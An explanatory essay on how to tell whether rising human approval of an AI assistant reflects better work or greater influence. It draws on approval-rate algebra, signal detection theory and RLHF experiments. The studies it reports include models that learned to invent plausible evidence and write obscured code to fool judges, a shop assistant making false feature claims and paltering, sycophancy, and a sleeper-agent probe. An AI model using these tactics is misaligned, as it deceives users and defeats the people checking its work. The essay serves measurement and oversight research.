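# Telling an AI's growing influence over people from its growing competence: how to measure manipulation

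## Why a rising score does not say what has improved

Companies that build AI assistants judge whether a new version is better largely by how people react to it. People rate its answers, choose between two of them, and take or ignore its advice. Measuring manipulation means working out how much of a change in those reactions comes from better work and how much comes from greater influence over people. This draws on the statistics of imperfect tests and on the psychology and philosophy of persuasion.

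Suppose a company's assistant answers programming questions, and reviewers mark a sample of its answers as correct or incorrect. They accept 60 per cent of the old version's answers and 70 per cent of the new version's. The new version may well write better code, but the same ten-point rise would appear if the code were no better and the new version either defended its bugs more convincingly or explained its working programs more clearly.

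The worry comes from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects human ratings of a model's outputs, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjusts the first model until its outputs score highly. Correctness affects the reward only through the raters' judgment, so a wrong output that looks right to them earns the same reward as a right one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that people accepted more wrong answers from models after this training.

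### The vocabulary

Influence is any change in what a person believes, feels or does that would not have happened without the system. Persuasion is a narrower term for an attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether the means are fair or unfair. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, and deception, which means causing false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, nests the terms in much the same way.

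A capability gain is an improvement in how well a system does a task, judged by a standard that does not depend on whether anyone was convinced. Such a standard is an answer key if someone sets it independently of the judges whose approval is being studied. If the task is to write a program, the answer key might be a thorough set of automatic tests that the reviewers never see.

None of this vocabulary is settled. Some philosophers reserve "persuasion" for giving reasons, and *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* notes that no single account of manipulation has won acceptance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes that the manipulated person does not fully know or understand what is going on. Jones and Bergen doubt that the rational can be sharply separated from the manipulative, and give the example of a speaker who makes a case entirely out of true but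 carefully selected facts. Anyone who wants to count manipulative acts therefore has to decide beforehand which acts qualify, and two careful people may decide differently.

Deception is also hard to measure because ordinary definitions of lying require a speaker who means to mislead, and researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions at all. Defining deception by its effect avoids this problem, but then a confident mistake counts as deception if a user believes it. Jones and Bergen accept this broad definition but use a separate term, strategic deception, for systems that mislead selectively when instructions or rewards favour it.

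### What goes into an approval rate

Every output in the reviewers' sample is either correct or wrong, so every approved output is either a correct one that they accepted or a wrong one that they accepted. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that the reviewers approve, and f the share of wrong outputs that they approve (the false approval rate). The overall approval rate a is then

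$$a = p\,t + (1-p)\,f.$$

The formula is old. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classical misclassification relationship and pairs it with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Developers who use one language model to grade another have recently revived the formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive it from the law of total probability and warn that a reported improvement may come from the judge's errors rather than a real gain. They treat the machine as the fallible judge and human opinion as the truth. The same algebra works for studying influence on people, with humans as the fallible judge and an answer key as the truth.

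Suppose half of the old version's answers are correct (p = 0.50), and reviewers approve 80 per cent of the correct answers (t = 0.80) and 40 per cent of the wrong ones (f = 0.40). Out of 1,000 answers, they approve 400 correct ones and 200 wrong ones, so the approval rate is a = 0.60. Raising p, t or f alone can bring it to 0.70.

| Version | p | t | f | a | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
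|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 33% |
| More answers are correct | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 14% |
| Wrong answers convince more often | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 43% |
| Correct answers are better explained | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 29% |

The last column matters most to users because it gives the chance that an answer is wrong despite passing review. That chance ranges from 14 to 43 per cent across three versions with identical approval.

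Real changes will usually combine these cases, and a combination can be worse than any single row. Suppose correctness falls to p = 0.40 while t rises to 0.85 and f to 0.60. Approval is again 0.34 + 0.36 = 0.70. The assistant has become worse at programming, but its score has risen by ten points, and slightly more than half of the answers reviewers approve are wrong.

Approval also responds weakly to competence when the reviewers are not very good at judging answers. Raising p by one point raises a by only t − f points, here 0.4 of a point, because the reviewers would have approved many of those answers even if they were wrong. Correctness therefore had to rise 25 points to produce ten points of approval. Raising f by one point raises a by 1 − p points, here half a point. At these values, training for approval gains more from a point of f than from a point of p, though the formula does not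 include how hard each is to obtain. If t equals f, the reviewers cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and approval carries no information about correctness.

A tempting repair is to measure t and f once and then solve for the missing quantity:

$$p = \frac{a - f}{t - f}.$$

With the old version's rates, this gives (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.75 for the new version. This estimate is right if the new version is more competent. If it has only become more convincing, the estimate is 25 points too high, because the calculation assumes that reviewers respond to the new version as they did to the old one, which is what we need to find out.

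In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge how two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On the biology questions, one judge's t − f was about 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models in that subject could make the better model look worse by a statistically significant margin. Human reviewers' error rates may vary more or less between systems than those of these judges. Either way, evaluators have to measure t and f again for each version, which requires an answer key.

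Even then, a higher f shows only that people accept a larger share of the wrong answers, not why. The new version may be arguing for its errors more skilfully, or its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### A better doctor also changes more minds

Suppose two doctors work in the same practice and patients follow the second one's advice more often. She may frighten them, make better diagnoses, or take ten minutes to explain what the tablets do. Her influence is greater in each case, and it would be odd to hold it against her before finding out the reason.

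The same goes for machines. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that many AI systems are economically and socially useful directly because they influence people. An exercise reminder, for example, fails if it changes nobody's behaviour. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, an article on language models in medicine, recounts a trial in which GPT-4 argued with people who believed conspiracy theories and lastingly weakened those beliefs. This is a large influence on what people think, and most observers would call it beneficial. Similarly, in the table above, the version with better explanations changes the reviewers' verdicts on 100 of 1,000 answers, every time toward the truth.

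So influence is a poor proxy for manipulation, and good or bad results are not much better. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) observes that rational persuasion can still lead to harm, for instance when people lack access to important information. Manipulation can also have good results, as when a doctor terrifies a patient into taking the right medicine. If an assistant flatters a reviewer into approving a correct program, t rises in the formula just as it would if the reviewer had approved the program after finally understanding it. A system may therefore be manipulating reviewers even if the false approval rate stays flat.

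### The skills that serve both

Competence and persuasiveness mostly grow from the same abilities, so a test can't easily measure one without the other. Jones and Bergen list several reasons why language models might persuade well, including broad knowledge, which lets a model supply little-known facts and answer unusual objections, and the ability to represent what another person thinks. A tutor needs both, because to explain a proof she has to know it and guess where the student has gone wrong. A salesman makes the same kind of guess about which doubt is holding up the purchase, and fluent writing helps both of them.

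*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, in text conversations about British policy. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across thirteen human and AI conditions, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

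Quickly producing a lot of relevant information is close to what people want from an assistant, but the accuracy of that information seems to have mattered little. Counting only the accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (75 per cent of the variation), and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This evidence is limited, because the restriction on the AI changed message length and speed together, and the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation over thirteen averages. Still, the result fits an ability that can inform or mislead people, depending on whether the claims are true, with the listener barely noticing the difference.

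Suppose the new version writes more fluently and includes more supporting detail, but is correct just as often as before. Approval rises by ten points for both correct and wrong answers, to t = 0.90 and f = 0.50, so the approval formula gives a = 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. This can happen without anyone training the system to mislead, because a skill that is useful in itself has raised approval of everything the system produces, including its errors.

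Persuasion tests can also partly measure general capability. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on fifteen language models, with another model playing the listener in most of the tests. On a test of arguing for opinions about social and political issues, the models' ranking correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. A developer who saw that persuasion score rise from one model to the next would have learned little except that the newer model was more capable. Scores on other tests, mostly of manipulative tasks, did not follow capability in this way, so how much a persuasion score reflects capability depends on what the test asks for.

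### Whether people moved, how, and for whom

What someone suspicious of a rising score wants to know comes apart into separate questions. Did people move, compared with what they would have thought or done without the system? By what means did the system move them? And toward whose ends: the user's own, those of the company that runs the system, or whatever its training happened to reward? (What it would mean for a system to have ends of its own is a harder matter, and it takes a different kind of test.)

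An experiment at Google DeepMind shows why answering one of these questions does not answer another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations with participants about public policy, personal finance and health, each time with a hidden instruction to argue for one option. In some conversations, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

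In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of the listed tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. The two groups of participants did not differ significantly in how far they changed their beliefs or acted on them, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Results in the finance and health conversations were mixed, with the manipulative instructions producing more change on some outcomes. But the policy result is enough to show that tactics and effects cannot be inferred from each other. Akbulut and colleagues called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, since it counts everyone whose beliefs or actions changed, whether because of a sound argument or a trick.

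Whose goal the influence serves is another separate question. In the finance conversations, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and the model argued for whichever fund it had been secretly instructed to promote. If it had used only accurate figures and sensible reasons, a check for manipulative tactics would have found nothing, but people would still have moved their money toward a goal that somebody else had chosen without telling them.

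## Comparing human approval with known answers

An evaluator who already knows the right answers can measure how often people accept wrong ones. The evaluator picks tasks with an answer key, collects the old and new models' outputs on the same tasks, and gives them to judges who don't have the key and don't know which model wrote each output. Each judge sees a task only once, because the same question is easier the second time. The evaluator then checks the results against the key and reports four figures for each model: correctness, approval, false approval, and judging error, which is the share of all verdicts that either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

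Judges should get roughly as much time as reviewers have in the setting the evaluator cares about. If they get far too little, they will be guessing. Unlimited time makes them nearly as accurate as the answer key, so their false approval rate is a poor guide to how often a busy reviewer will approve wrong answers.

### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues ran this procedure on small models before and after RLHF. They distinguished three rewards: correctness, which a developer wants; the rating a person gives under time pressure, which a developer can usually observe; and an automatic proxy for that rating. Training raises the proxy rather than the rating itself, because asking people at every step would cost too much.

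Wen and colleagues took their reading task from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Three to five readers with no time limit had settled each answer. Wen and colleagues cut the four options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, where each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. They used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, each with about seven billion parameters.

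The reading experiments used two proxies. One was a task-specific reward model trained to imitate human verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, judges in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This proxy correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the judges correlated with each other (0.63). It predicted approval better than full correctness did, which correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

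Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage, had three minutes per answer, and earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten computing or electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each, could write and run their own tests, and earned between $1 and $9 depending on whether they were right and how sure they were. Everyone answered on a five-step confidence scale, and anything above 50 per cent counted as approval.

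| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Judging error | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Error rose for 71 to 90 per cent of the judges, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Laziness did not cause it either, since the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

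### Why count only the questions both models got wrong

The false approval rates in the table come only from questions that both versions answered incorrectly. This restriction addresses a problem the approval formula doesn't solve, which is that false approval can rise because a model's remaining errors are harder to spot.

Suppose the old model gets 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones wrong, and judges accept 20 per cent of the wrong answers to easy questions and 60 per cent of the wrong answers to hard ones. Its false approval rate is 40 per cent. The new model gets 40 of those easy questions right and is otherwise the same. Judges now accept 2 of the 10 remaining easy errors and 30 of the 50 hard ones, so the rate rises to 53 per cent even though the model has only become more accurate. Comparing the models only on the 60 questions both got wrong avoids this false alarm, because the rate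 there is 53 per cent for each.

Restricting the comparison to shared errors works especially well on QuALITY. With only two options, two wrong models have chosen the same wrong answer, so only their arguments differ. Two wrong programs, however, can have quite different bugs, and one may be harder to find for reasons unrelated to manipulation. A rate measured on shared errors may also differ from the rate over all of a model's errors, so it does not belong in the approval formula.

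### How the wrong answers got through

The judges wrote down their reasons. On the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but the older model's inventions were sometimes nonsense, while the trained model produced plausible statistics and quotations. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong option. The older model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which made its faulty reasoning apparent. The trained model defended the same option throughout, and its fallacies were subtler.

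In programming, the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test that a judge wrote, while the older model's typically failed the first. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests but fooled its judge, while a different judge caught the older model's program, which passed 58.3 per cent. The trained model split its code into fewer helper functions and used more tangled control flow, so judges gave up on reading it and relied on their tests. It also made fewer of the out-of-range errors that judges look for first, which is an improvement but also removes the clue that used to expose a bad program. So even here, only some of the changes deserve to be called manipulation.

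Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, could detect the deception without human judges. Similar probes had scored 99.3 per cent, where 50 is chance, at detecting a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. This is likely because the trigger puts a sleeper agent into a distinct state that a probe can detect, whereas a model that has drifted toward convincing outputs may have no separate state for its bad programs, and may not represent them as bad at all. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore fail on deception that arises unintentionally.

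### What the reward models could not see

The strength of these results depends on whether training could have rewarded correct answers, and on the reading task it mostly could not. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. Using GPT-4o as a checker, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

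They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward, giving both models the whole passage, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and asking for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50. When they truncated the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. So some of the original pattern depended on the older model or the prompts, but truncating the passage accounted for most of the lack of improvement.

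Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had made the reward flawed on purpose, to represent real judges who don't have time to check long articles. They added that many companies without large computing budgets also truncate text. This defence has some merit, but their judges had the passage, and the original paper described the training as a standard pipeline without mentioning the withheld text.

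I think the experiment shows that judges can become much worse at catching a model's errors while their approval goes up, and that comparing their judgments with an answer key reveals this. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the corrected model's effect on false approval is unknown. The programming result is more reliable because its proxy did run tests, though the code truncated around a third of the problem descriptions there too, and its cap on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

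Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the training reward came from the answer key. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval grew far less than under the proxies. This supports their view that the flawed proxy caused the problem, but it doesn't answer the critique, because the answer key supplied the information that the reward models had lacked.

### Harder to judge, or judges more trusting

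False approval can rise because wrong outputs have become harder to tell from right ones, or because judges have become more willing to approve any output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, provides a separate number for each.

Imagine that every output gives a judge some impression of quality, and that the judge approves whatever clears a bar. Right and wrong outputs each produce a bell curve of impressions, with the curve for right outputs further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a lean toward approval. With t for the share of correct outputs approved (the hits) and f for the false approval rate,

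$$d' = z(t) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(t) + z(f)],$$

where z(q) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share q of the curve below it. With hits of 0.80 and false approvals of 0.40, d′ is 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.10.

| Invented case | t | f | d′ | c | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.40 |
| Wrong outputs look better | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
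| Judges are more trusting | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

If false approvals rise to 0.60 and hits stay the same, d′ falls to about 0.59, which means the outputs have become harder to judge. If hits rise to 0.90 and false approvals to 0.57, d′ hardly moves, which means the judges have only lowered their threshold for approval. The plain difference t − f can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it shrinks in both. The criterion can also mislead. It drops in the middle row even though no judge has changed, because better-looking wrong outputs raise the midpoint from which it is measured while the judges' threshold stays the same.

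Wen and colleagues did not report hits separately, but their figures allow an estimate. Judging error is p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers approved (the hit rate), and f is the share of incorrect answers approved. Subtracting this error from the approval rate cancels the false approvals and leaves p(2t − 1). In programming, approval rose 14.3 points and error rose 14.4, so this difference barely changed. Correctness also barely changed, so the hit rate stayed about the same. In reading, where about half the answers were correct, the same calculation gives a hit rate about two points higher under the general reward and about ten points lower under the task-specific one. False approvals rose sharply in all three settings. This pattern reflects judges becoming less sensitive to correctness, not more trusting.

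A shift that leaves d′ unchanged may still be harmful. The judges didn't know which model they were reading, so in a design like this one a general rise in trust has to come from something in the outputs, such as fluent prose or flattery. Mathematically, lowering the threshold for approval is the same as making all outputs, right and wrong, look better by an equal amount. The theory can show that the wrong outputs gained no special advantage, but not that the advantage shared by all outputs was gained fairly.

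The calculation also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, but often they aren't. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found unequal widths in all three. The ratio ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 for human recognition memory. When the widths differ, d′ can change even if only the bar has moved. Confidence ratings help because each step on the scale acts as a separate bar and gives its own pair of rates. An evaluator can plot these pairs and measure the area under the curve, which is the chance that a judge is more confident in a random correct output than in a random wrong one.

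Moving a judge's criterion leaves sensitivity only roughly unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) had language models sort texts into human-written and AI-written, after telling them that either 20 or 80 per cent were AI-written. The stated share moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, but it also changed d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Human judges may be more or less steady than these models. Still, I wouldn't conclude much from a change in d′ of 0.1 or 0.2, and judges should get the same instructions for both versions, including any hint about how many outputs are wrong.

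### When the system had the right answer

A wrong output in an experiment like Wen's may be an honest mistake. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ruled out that explanation by controlling what the assistant knew. In a simulated shop, a customer asked for a product with a certain feature. The assistant had private product data, which either showed that the cheapest item had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this unspecified. This data served as the answer key, and a language model classified the assistant's claims.

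RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48 per cent, to more than four in five. It also raised the rate at which the model claimed that an item had a feature, from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent when the data didn't show whether it did, and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent when the data showed that it didn't.

Signal detection analysis also applies to these figures, with the assistant treated as the judge. Before training, the assistant claimed the feature for 87.5 per cent of the items that had it and 11.8 per cent of those that lacked it, a d′ of about 2.3. After training, the shares were 97.8 and 67.9 per cent, a d′ of about 1.5. Its claims had become less informative, but the larger change was in its criterion, which went from almost exactly neutral to −1.2, meaning that it had become more willing to claim the feature.

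Liang and colleagues tested whether training had confused the model about the facts or made it less committed to reporting them. They estimated its belief from the probability it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question, and defined a Bullshit Index as one minus the size of the correlation between belief and claim. At 0, the claims follow the beliefs or systematically invert them, as a consistent liar's would. At 1, claims and beliefs are uncorrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after training, and they concluded that the model still had the facts but was less committed to reporting them. However, this correlation also weakens when nearly every claim is a yes, so the index partly reflects the shift in criterion. Multiple-choice probabilities are also an imperfect measure of what a model believes.

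They also estimated how much the misleading tactics harmed customers. After training, the most harmful tactic was paltering, which means misleading with literally true statements. Its estimated effect on the value of customers' purchases nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89, while the effect of unsupported claims stayed close to −0.55. A fact-checker who marks each sentence true or false would miss paltering, so the answer key has to cover the customer's decision as well as the sentences.

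### When training makes it worse

Whether RLHF increases misleading behaviour depends on which answers the reward favours. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For gentle training, the change in the share of agreeing answers is approximately

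$$\beta \,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r),$$

with the covariance taken over the answers the model gave before training. So sycophancy grows if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones, and shrinks if they earn less. Under hard training a few agreeing answers with extreme rewards can reverse the direction.

Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 30 per cent of the time, every answer that agrees gets a reward 0.5 higher than every answer that corrects it, and β is 2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, which raises the rate of agreement to 54 per cent. If the model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time before training, the rate would rise to under 3 per cent, because the reward would have little agreement to amplify.

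The reward's bias depends on the preferences of the people who compare answers, but a simple majority doesn't decide it. In the standard model of such comparisons, the bias depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, so a few strong objections to bad answers can outweigh many mild preferences for them. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

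Shapira and colleagues also measured the tilt by generating, for each question, 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scoring them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the others. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but this test of direction did not depend on either.

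Given questions with known answers, an evaluator can measure the tilt before training and without human judges. The tilt also explains the dispute over the 2024 experiment. A reward model that is not given the passage has no way to favour the right answer, so training favours whatever makes an argument sound good.

### When no answer key exists

Many tasks people give an assistant have no test suite, so evaluators have to build a substitute for the answer key. They usually use a panel of experts with no time limit, which is how QuALITY got its own answer key. This works when experts can find the answer by spending more time, as they can for a question about a passage or a proof.

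When looking longer doesn't help, a panel can be unanimous and useless. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports how 15 specialists predicted the results of experiments comparing versions of web pages. They agreed with each other well (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but against the real outcomes they scored 48.5 per cent. Their majority vote got 24 of 50 right, and their confident calls were no better. The number of independent opinions in a panel of n people whose verdicts correlate at ρ is about

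$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

and with n = 15 and ρ = 0.54 this comes to 1.8. Adding experts who share the same folk wisdom adds almost nothing, so agreement within the panel is no proof that it can replace a key.

Mistakes that experts share with ordinary judges are a particular problem when measuring false approval, because the more convincing the errors are, the more of them go uncounted. Say 50 outputs are wrong and ordinary judges approve 30 of them, a false approval rate of 60 per cent. If the same polished wording also fools the experts on 15 of those 30, the experts record only 35 wrong outputs, of which the judges approved 15, and the measured rate is 43 per cent.

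Polished answers can mislead experts too. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to take dense answers and long reference lists as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. A panel used in place of an answer key should have to open the references, and its members should record their verdicts before they confer. They will still disagree on some questions, such as how much a particular experiment bears on whether an AI system is scheming, an example from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Splitting such a question into parts helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and some parts will depend just as much on judgment. If the experts still disagree, it's better to leave the item out of the false approval rate and report how many were left out than to force a verdict.

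Expert time is expensive, and an arrangement called sandwiching uses less of it. Less expert people supervise or judge the model, and an expert who took no part in the process checks the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses sandwiching to test how close non-experts can get to expert supervision. To measure influence, evaluators can calculate what share of the outputs rejected by the expert had been approved by the non-experts, and compare that share between the old and new versions. The expert need only check a random sample from each version, provided it includes outputs that the non-experts rejected. Lee and colleagues use a labelled sample in this way to correct the rest of the scores. In their example, a judge passes 30 per cent of wrong answers and fails 10 per cent of right ones, and so overrates weak models and underrates strong ones.

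Giving the non-experts an AI helper may not make them better judges. In the two studies of *Confirmation bias* (2025), people with structured assistance did no better overall than people who just discussed the question with the model. The model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement.

Events eventually show whether forecasts, diagnoses and business advice were right. Judges record their verdicts now, and the evaluator seals them until the outcome is known, then compares the two. This method exposed the web-page specialists' errors, which no panel could have done. However, only some advice ever gets a clear outcome, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Advice can also change its own outcome. If an assistant persuades enough customers that a shop is about to fail, the shop may fail, and the evaluator will then count the prediction as correct.

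## Measuring how far a system moves people

Some questions, such as whether someone ought to support a new law or keep their savings in a steadier fund, have no answer key. An evaluator can still measure a system's efficacy on these questions, meaning how far people's beliefs or actions change after contact with it, compared with a control group. The meaning of this comparison depends heavily on what the control group receives.

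### Why it takes a trial

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on her team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen describes five kinds of test, roughly in order of rising cost. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model complies when asked to influence a user in unacceptable ways. Automated multi-turn tests put the model in a long conversation with a simulated user, usually a second model, and track when it starts trying to influence that user. In red teaming, experts attack the model to provoke bad behaviour. Usage monitoring analyses real chat logs after release. In a randomised controlled trial, real people talk to systems under randomly assigned conditions.

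Refusal benchmarks, simulated conversations and red teaming test what the model produces. They can show that a reply contains a persuasive argument, but how well the argument works depends on who reads it, what that person already thought, and how long the conversation has lasted. Gausen says refusal benchmarks and simulated conversations are the most common because developers can run them regularly.

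Usage monitoring involves real people but has no comparison group. Suppose 40 per cent of people who asked an assistant about their pension moved the money within a month. Many probably asked because they were already thinking of moving it, and the usage logs contain no record of what they would have done without the assistant. A trial can't show what any one person would have done either, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from what the researchers did differently.

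### The Google DeepMind trials

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in total. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read the one-sided cards. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Half of this group talked with the version that had only a hidden goal, and half with the version that was also told to manipulate. Everyone then gave their view again.

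The policies were real, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The financial funds and health supplements were invented. Each pair offered a trade-off, for instance between a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30 per cent of users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their new views. They first asked participants to commit in principle, by signing a petition or agreeing to consult a financial or health adviser. Then they asked for money. Participants could donate part of a bonus (up to $3 in the US) to a campaigning organisation, stake an extra dollar on the investment strategy they had just chosen, or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement.

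The researchers counted a belief as "strengthened" if the person started at exactly 50 or already leaned toward the side that the AI or the cards were promoting, and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted a belief as "flipped" if the person started out leaning the other way and crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs make the results easy to report but lose information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 5 to 48 does not.

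The paper reports most results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. If 45 of 100 people change their minds after talking to the AI and 30 of 100 do after reading the cards, the odds are 45/55 and 30/70, and the ratio is

$$\frac{45/55}{30/70} \approx 1.9.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If the number of people who change their minds rises from 30 in 100 to 45, the odds ratio is about 1.9, even though only 1.5 times as many people changed their minds. A rise from 3 in 100 to between 5 and 6 gives the same ratio, but the AI has then changed the outcome for two or three people instead of fifteen. Because the ratio doesn't give the number of people affected, the underlying shares, worked out here from the paper's counts, are easier to interpret.

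| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
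| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed beliefs more than the cards did in policy and finance, especially in finance. More people signed a petition after talking to the AI (39 to 40 per cent, against 34 per cent with the cards), but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. The AI significantly changed what people did with their bonus only in finance.

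The finance result is also the hardest to call manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have let people engage with the technical details more deeply than the cards did. If so, part of the largest effect in the paper came from something like teaching, even though the system had a hidden goal.

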